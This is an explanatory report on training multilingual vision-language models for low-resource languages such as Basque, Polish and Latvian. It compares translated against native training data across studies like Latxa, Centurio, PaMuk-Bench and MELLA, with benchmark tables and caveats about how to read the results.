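Basque had no large collection of images with text, so the researchers used only open systems to translate English ones. They translated 2.8 million short web captions with a system that works sentence by sentence. The second collection has 146,000 images, each with a question and a long answer. Sentence-by-sentence translation loses the coherence of long answers, so they translated this collection with the 70-billion-parameter version of Latxa, a family of Llama 3.1 models adapted to Basque.

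Training had two stages:

1. Train only the layer that connects a CLIP image encoder to the backbone, using captions that are 80% Basque and 20% English.
2. Train the connecting layer and the backbone together on the 146,000 questions and answers, in one of four mixtures of Basque and English.

The mixtures had the same images and questions and differed only in language. The researchers trained two backbones of 8 billion parameters, Latxa and the standard Llama 3.1, on each mixture, which gave eight models.

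The models answered 2,500 questions from each of three English benchmarks, in the original and in Basque translation. VQAv2 has short-answer questions about photographs, A-OKVQA has four-option questions that need some general knowledge, and PixMo-CapQA has yes/no questions. Guessing would average about 25% across the three. The models had no training on any of the three, so the scores are zero-shot.

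### What 20% Basque achieved

Arana and colleagues published the scores for each mixture as charts, with only a few exact figures. The table gives their main results.

| Share of Basque in stage 2 | Basque questions in training | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | Basque VQAv2 score of the Llama model rises significantly once Basque text without images is added |
| 20% | about 29,000 | Basque VQAv2 score 3 points (Llama) or 2 points (Latxa) below that of the 100% mixture |
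| 80% | about 117,000 | Best average over the three tests and both languages: 62% for Latxa, 61% for Llama |
| 100% | 146,000 | English VQAv2 score falls sharply |

Increasing the number of Basque training questions from 29,000 to 146,000 raised scores by only 2 or 3 points, and the sampling error with 2,500 test questions is about 2 points. The 80% mixture scored highest by a very small margin. The researchers also cite Pangea, in which scores stopped rising once more than about 20% of the training data was multilingual.

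However, the 20% applies only to the second stage. In the first stage, 80% of the captions were in Basque for every model, including those that later trained only on English questions. The backbone didn't change in that stage, so it can't have learned Basque from the captions, but the connecting layer may have adapted to them. The experiment doesn't show how a model would perform with 20% Basque in both stages.

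The test questions may also suit these models unusually well, because Latxa 70B translated both the tests and the training questions. A Basque speaker would probably word some questions differently. Four native speakers checked samples of the translated tests and rejected 16% of the items from VQAv2, 14% from PixMo-CapQA and 3% from A-OKVQA.

The researchers also tried adding 29,000 text-only instructions, 80% of them in Basque. This helped most when the image questions were all in English and the backbone was Llama. The model seems to have learned to answer questions about images in English and then, with the help of Basque text, to do the same in Basque. That would be useful for other languages, since text is much easier to find than captioned images.

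Training on images also made the models worse at BertaQA, a text-only multiple-choice trivia test in Basque. Scores fell less with the extra text, but the drop was still considerable, especially for the Latxa models.

### Why the Basque backbone made little difference

Latxa and Llama did about equally well as backbones in most mixtures, although the researchers had expected Latxa to do better. Native speakers also judged the models' written Basque by comparing their answers to 199 open questions about images. They preferred Latxa's answer 23% of the time and Llama's 20%, and called 54% ties, while the rest were inconclusive. GPT-5, as a judge, called fewer ties and preferred each model about equally often.

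Both models in this comparison trained on the 80% mixture, so the Llama version learned from about 117,000 Basque questions and answers that Latxa 70B had translated. It probably gained some of Latxa's command of Basque that way, so the comparison doesn't show that a developer can do without a Basque language model.

The judging may also have obscured differences in fluency. The raters first considered whether an answer was relevant and in Basque, then whether it was correct, and last how good the Basque was. Counting errors per 100 words, as linguists did for Latvian, would be a stricter test of fluency.

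### Centurio: a hundred languages and a few thousand examples each

In *Centurio*, Geigle, Schneider and colleagues (2025) varied the number of training languages and the share of English data. They ran most of their experiments with Phi 3.5, a 3.8-billion-parameter backbone, and repeated some with Llama 3 8B. They machine-translated English training data and tested the models on 13 tasks in 43 languages, grouping the languages into the five tiers of Joshi and colleagues.

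In the first experiment, half of the translatable training data stayed in English, and the other languages shared the rest equally. When the researchers increased the number of other languages from 6 to 99, each language's share fell from about 51,000 examples to 3,100. This did little harm to the languages already included. The highest tier scored 34.0% with 6 languages and 34.4% with 99, while English fell from 53.7% to 52.6%.

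The next table compares training only in English with training in all 100 languages. The tiers can't be compared with each other, because the tasks don't all cover the same languages. All figures are percentages.

| Languages tested | Captions in the right language, English training | Captions in the right language, 100 languages | Score on tasks that need no written answer, English training | Same tasks, 100 languages |
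|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 (least data) | 0.2 | 72.9 | 33.0 | 36.1 |
| Tier 2 | 0.2 | 98.2 | 32.5 | 34.3 |
| Tier 3 | 0.1 | 95.4 | 36.3 | 39.1 |
| Tier 4 | 2.4 | 97.8 | 38.5 | 39.8 |
| Tier 5 (most data) | 6.2 | 98.2 | 42.9 | 42.7 |
| English | 100.0 | 100.0 | 55.7 | 54.6 |

The biggest change was in the language of the captions. A model trained only in English almost never wrote captions in the requested language, while a model trained on all 100 languages nearly always did, except in the lowest tier. On tasks where the model only had to choose an answer, the gain was at most 3 points. The translated examples seem to have taught the model to reply in the right language much more than they improved its understanding.

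Languages with no training examples also benefited. Training in only English and six high-resource languages raised the share of captions in the right language from 0.1% to 82% in tier 3. These results are hard to reconcile with experiments on early LLaVA models, in which translating the training examples into German lowered the share of replies in the right language. The two studies used different backbones and data, so it is unclear why their results differ.

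The second experiment kept all 100 languages and varied the share of English. The first row below comes from the English-only model in the first experiment. The example counts are estimated from the size of the training set, and the scores are percentages averaged over all tasks.

| English share | Examples per other language | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | Tier 5 | English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
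| 100% | 0 | 14.4 | 30.4 | 24.4 | 28.5 | 53.6 |
| 90% | 600 | 15.9 | 31.2 | 27.6 | 34.1 | 54.8 |
| 75% | 1,600 | 18.5 | 31.5 | 30.7 | 34.6 | 54.1 |
| 50% | 3,100 | 19.3 | 32.6 | 30.7 | 34.4 | 52.6 |
| 25% | 4,700 | 19.7 | 35.5 | 29.9 | 33.0 | 50.3 |
| 1% | 6,200 | 19.1 | 30.3 | 28.8 | 31.7 | 48.9 |

The highest tier of languages got nearly all of its gain from about 600 examples per language, and 1,600 were enough for tier 3. The lowest tiers did best with about 4,700. With more than that, performance fell in every tier, perhaps because machine translations were replacing clean English examples.

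Captions made more difference to the lower tiers. When Geigle and colleagues first trained the model on 1.3 million English captions, the other languages gained at most 1.4 points. When they translated half of the captions, about 6,600 per language, tier 2 rose by 7 points and tier 1 by 3.5. English did almost as well as with English captions alone. Doubling the number of translated captions brought no further gain.

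Reading text inside images was harder to teach. The researchers added 500,000 computer-generated images of text and trained the image encoder as well. With half of these images in English, accuracy at reading labels on charts rose from 23% to 42% for languages in Latin script, but only from 0.2% to 7% for other scripts. With all of them in English, accuracy for the Latin-script languages still reached 40%.

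The small amounts of data suggest that the backbones already had some command of most of these languages from their text training. A few thousand translated examples can teach a model to apply that knowledge to images, but they can't replace the text a backbone would need to learn a language it can barely use.

### PaMuk-Bench: fine-tuning on the benchmark's own tasks

Fine-tuning on 6,080 prompts in each language, also a modest amount of data, removed most of the language gap on *PaMuk-Bench*. But the models trained on the benchmark's own tasks, so their fine-tuned scores are not zero-shot and aren't directly comparable with the Basque results.

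The benchmark has five tasks: generating an image from a prompt, captioning, finding photographs that fit a prompt, predicting how hard a prompt will be for image generation, and predicting how hard it will be for retrieval. Its images are COCO photographs of everyday scenes and pictures from two image generators. It has no questions about images and doesn't test local knowledge.

The table shows captioning and retrieval results, averaged over Arabic, Danish, French, Hindi, Italian and Romanian. Captioning scores are spBLEU, which measures overlap with a reference caption on a scale from 0 to 100. Retrieval scores are the percentage of suitable photographs that the model places in its first ten results.

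| Task and model | English, zero-shot | Other six, zero-shot | Other six, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captioning, BLIP-2 | 12.7 | 0.1 | 15.0 |
| Captioning, Centurio | 11.5 | 9.4 | 14.7 |
| Captioning, LLaVA-1.5 7B | 2.1 | 1.2 | 14.2 |
| Captioning, Pangea 7B | 0.8 | 1.7 | 15.9 |
| Retrieval, CLIP | 32.8 | 3.0 | 21.8 |
| Retrieval, CLIP with a multilingual text encoder | 36.1 | 26.0 | 34.6 |
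| Retrieval, BLIP-2 | 39.5 | 3.6 | 16.3 |

The benchmark's developers acknowledge that the gap doesn't always close. In retrieval, only the CLIP model with a multilingual text encoder comes close to its English score. BLIP-2 is still 23 points behind.

In captioning, all four models end up above their English scores, but the researchers never fine-tuned them in English. Without fine-tuning, LLaVA scores low in English because it writes a paragraph where the reference caption is one short sentence. Asked for a Danish caption of three lambs in a pen, it wrote several sentences in English. After fine-tuning, it wrote *En flok får, der ligger i hø på et gulv* ("A flock of sheep lying in hay on a floor"), having learned both to write Danish and to keep captions short. Fine-tuning in English would probably have raised the English score too, so the real gap after fine-tuning is unknown.

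### Translated data and local knowledge

None of this training was meant to teach local knowledge. Arana and colleagues point out that their translated data contain no knowledge of Basque culture, and Geigle and colleagues also left culture out of their study.

The Polish LLaVA-PLLuM models show the difference between learning a language and learning about a culture. In *LLaVA-PLLuM*, Statkiewicz, Dobrzeniecka and colleagues combined Polish language models with the SigLIP 2 image encoder. They trained the models on 558,000 captions translated into Polish and then on 2 million instructions. The data were about 85% Polish and 15% English. Most of the Polish was machine-translated, but some of it, such as the captions for Wikipedia images, was originally written in Polish by people.

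They then tested the models on MMBench, a general English benchmark that they had machine-translated into Polish and corrected by hand. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Polish | English |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 Vicuna 13B | 69.8 | 74.4 |
| LLaVA-PLLuM 12B | 79.4 | 78.4 |
| LLaVA-Bielik 11B | 78.2 | 77.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 75.6 | 80.6 |
| Pixtral 12B | 82.1 | 84.3 |

LLaVA-PLLuM has no language gap on this test, while the older LLaVA model loses almost 5 points in Polish. Statkiewicz and colleagues see this as evidence that their model also recognises Polish context better. A translated English benchmark can't test that, and LLaVA-PLLuM came last on PoVisLE, whose questions are mostly about Polish culture. PoVisLE is also harder and compared it with newer and larger models, so missing cultural knowledge is probably not the only reason it ranked last.

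An alternative is to train on text that people wrote about local images. For *MELLA*, Gao, Fei and colleagues (2025) collected 6.8 million images from 24 websites in eight languages: Arabic, Czech, Hungarian, Korean, Russian, Serbian, Thai and Vietnamese. They call all eight low-resource, although Joshi and colleagues place Arabic in their top tier for language resources. For 2.7 million of the images, they kept the alt-text, a short description in a web page's code that screen readers can read aloud. For the rest, a VLM wrote a detailed English description, which they machine-translated.

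A model learns different things from translated descriptions than from website alt-text. One of the researchers' examples is a photograph of Prince Abdullah bin Bandar of Saudi Arabia. A model trained on translated descriptions may write fluently about a man in traditional Arab clothing and a patterned headdress, but alt-text from an Arabic website is more likely to give his name.

Gao and colleagues fine-tuned two open models separately for each language, on 80,000 to 140,000 examples. They measured local knowledge by the percentage of keywords from an image's alt-text that appeared in the model's answer. They scored the writing in longer descriptions with METEOR, which measures word overlap with a reference text, reported here on a scale from 0 to 100. The table shows averages over the eight languages, calculated from the published scores.

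| Training data | Keywords, InternVL2 8B | Keywords, Qwen2-VL 7B | METEOR, InternVL2 8B | METEOR, Qwen2-VL 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translated descriptions only | 2.3 | 2.2 | 25.0 | 24.7 |
| Native alt-text only | 7.4 | 2.4 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Translated, then native | 8.4 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Both together | 6.4 | 3.0 | 16.9 | 21.1 |

Before fine-tuning, the models found 1.8% and 2.2% of the keywords. Fine-tuning on translated descriptions hardly changed this. Fine-tuning on native alt-text quadrupled InternVL2's score, but the model then wrote very short texts and did badly on long descriptions. Training on both kept most of the keyword gain and much of the ability to write descriptions.

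The scores are still very low. InternVL2 trained on both kinds of data found 16% of the keywords in Czech but less than 10% in every other language, and Qwen2-VL gained less than 1 point on average. The test has only 100 alt-texts per language, taken from the same websites as the training data. Some of the gain could come from learning patterns specific to those sites, such as which names appear often, though the researchers report little overlap between the training and test images.

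Eight volunteers also compared InternVL2's answers before and after training on both kinds of data. The volunteers preferred the trained model in seven languages, but in Russian they preferred the original 69% of the time. This comparison can't show how much the native text contributed, because the volunteers didn't see answers from a model trained only on translations.

Pangea's results also suggest that cultural data helps. Its training included material from many cultures, and it scores 55% on CVQA, compared with 53% and 49% for the two final Centurio models, although both Centurio models have higher averages over all 14 tasks. The models differ in other ways too, so this is only weak evidence.

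Native text without images can supply some of the missing facts. HiTZ, the Basque research centre behind Latxa, has since adapted newer VLMs with Basque text, mainly from local media, newspapers, encyclopedias and blogs. According to HiTZ's *Latxa Qwen3.5 4B*, a version also trained on Galician and Catalan improved from 41% to 63% on BertaQA's questions about Basque culture and from 65% to 74% on those about the rest of the world. HiTZ gave the models five worked examples for these questions. The published tests have no images, so they don't measure image recognition, and in CulturalBind models often failed to recognise things they could describe.

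### What a comparable Latvian model might need

The Basque study gives a rough idea of what a similar Latvian model would take. The following is an inference from other languages, not a tested recipe. A developer could start with an ordinary 8-billion-parameter language model and translate two sets of English data:

- up to 2.8 million captions, to train the connecting layer
- about 29,000 questions and answers about images, for use with about 117,000 in English.

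Adding about 23,000 text-only Latvian instructions would probably help too. On the Basque researchers' hardware, the two training stages would take roughly 200 A100 GPU-hours, split across many GPUs. Much less translated data might be enough. Centurio used about 6,600 captions and 3,100 other examples per language, but it trained on 99 languages besides English, and Latvian might need more without the other languages.

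Translation is the least certain part of repeating the Basque work in Latvian. The Basque researchers had a 70-billion-parameter model that was adapted to Basque, and a Latvian project would need a translator of similar quality. It would also need native speakers to check the test questions, since those who checked the Basque questions rejected up to 16% of them.

A model made this way should answer in Latvian and handle everyday photographs reasonably well, but it would learn little about Latvia. The closest precedent for teaching that local knowledge is *MELLA*, which has 215,000 to 623,000 native alt-texts per language. Judging by its results, a similar Latvian collection would help a model name some local people and places, but it would still miss most of them.
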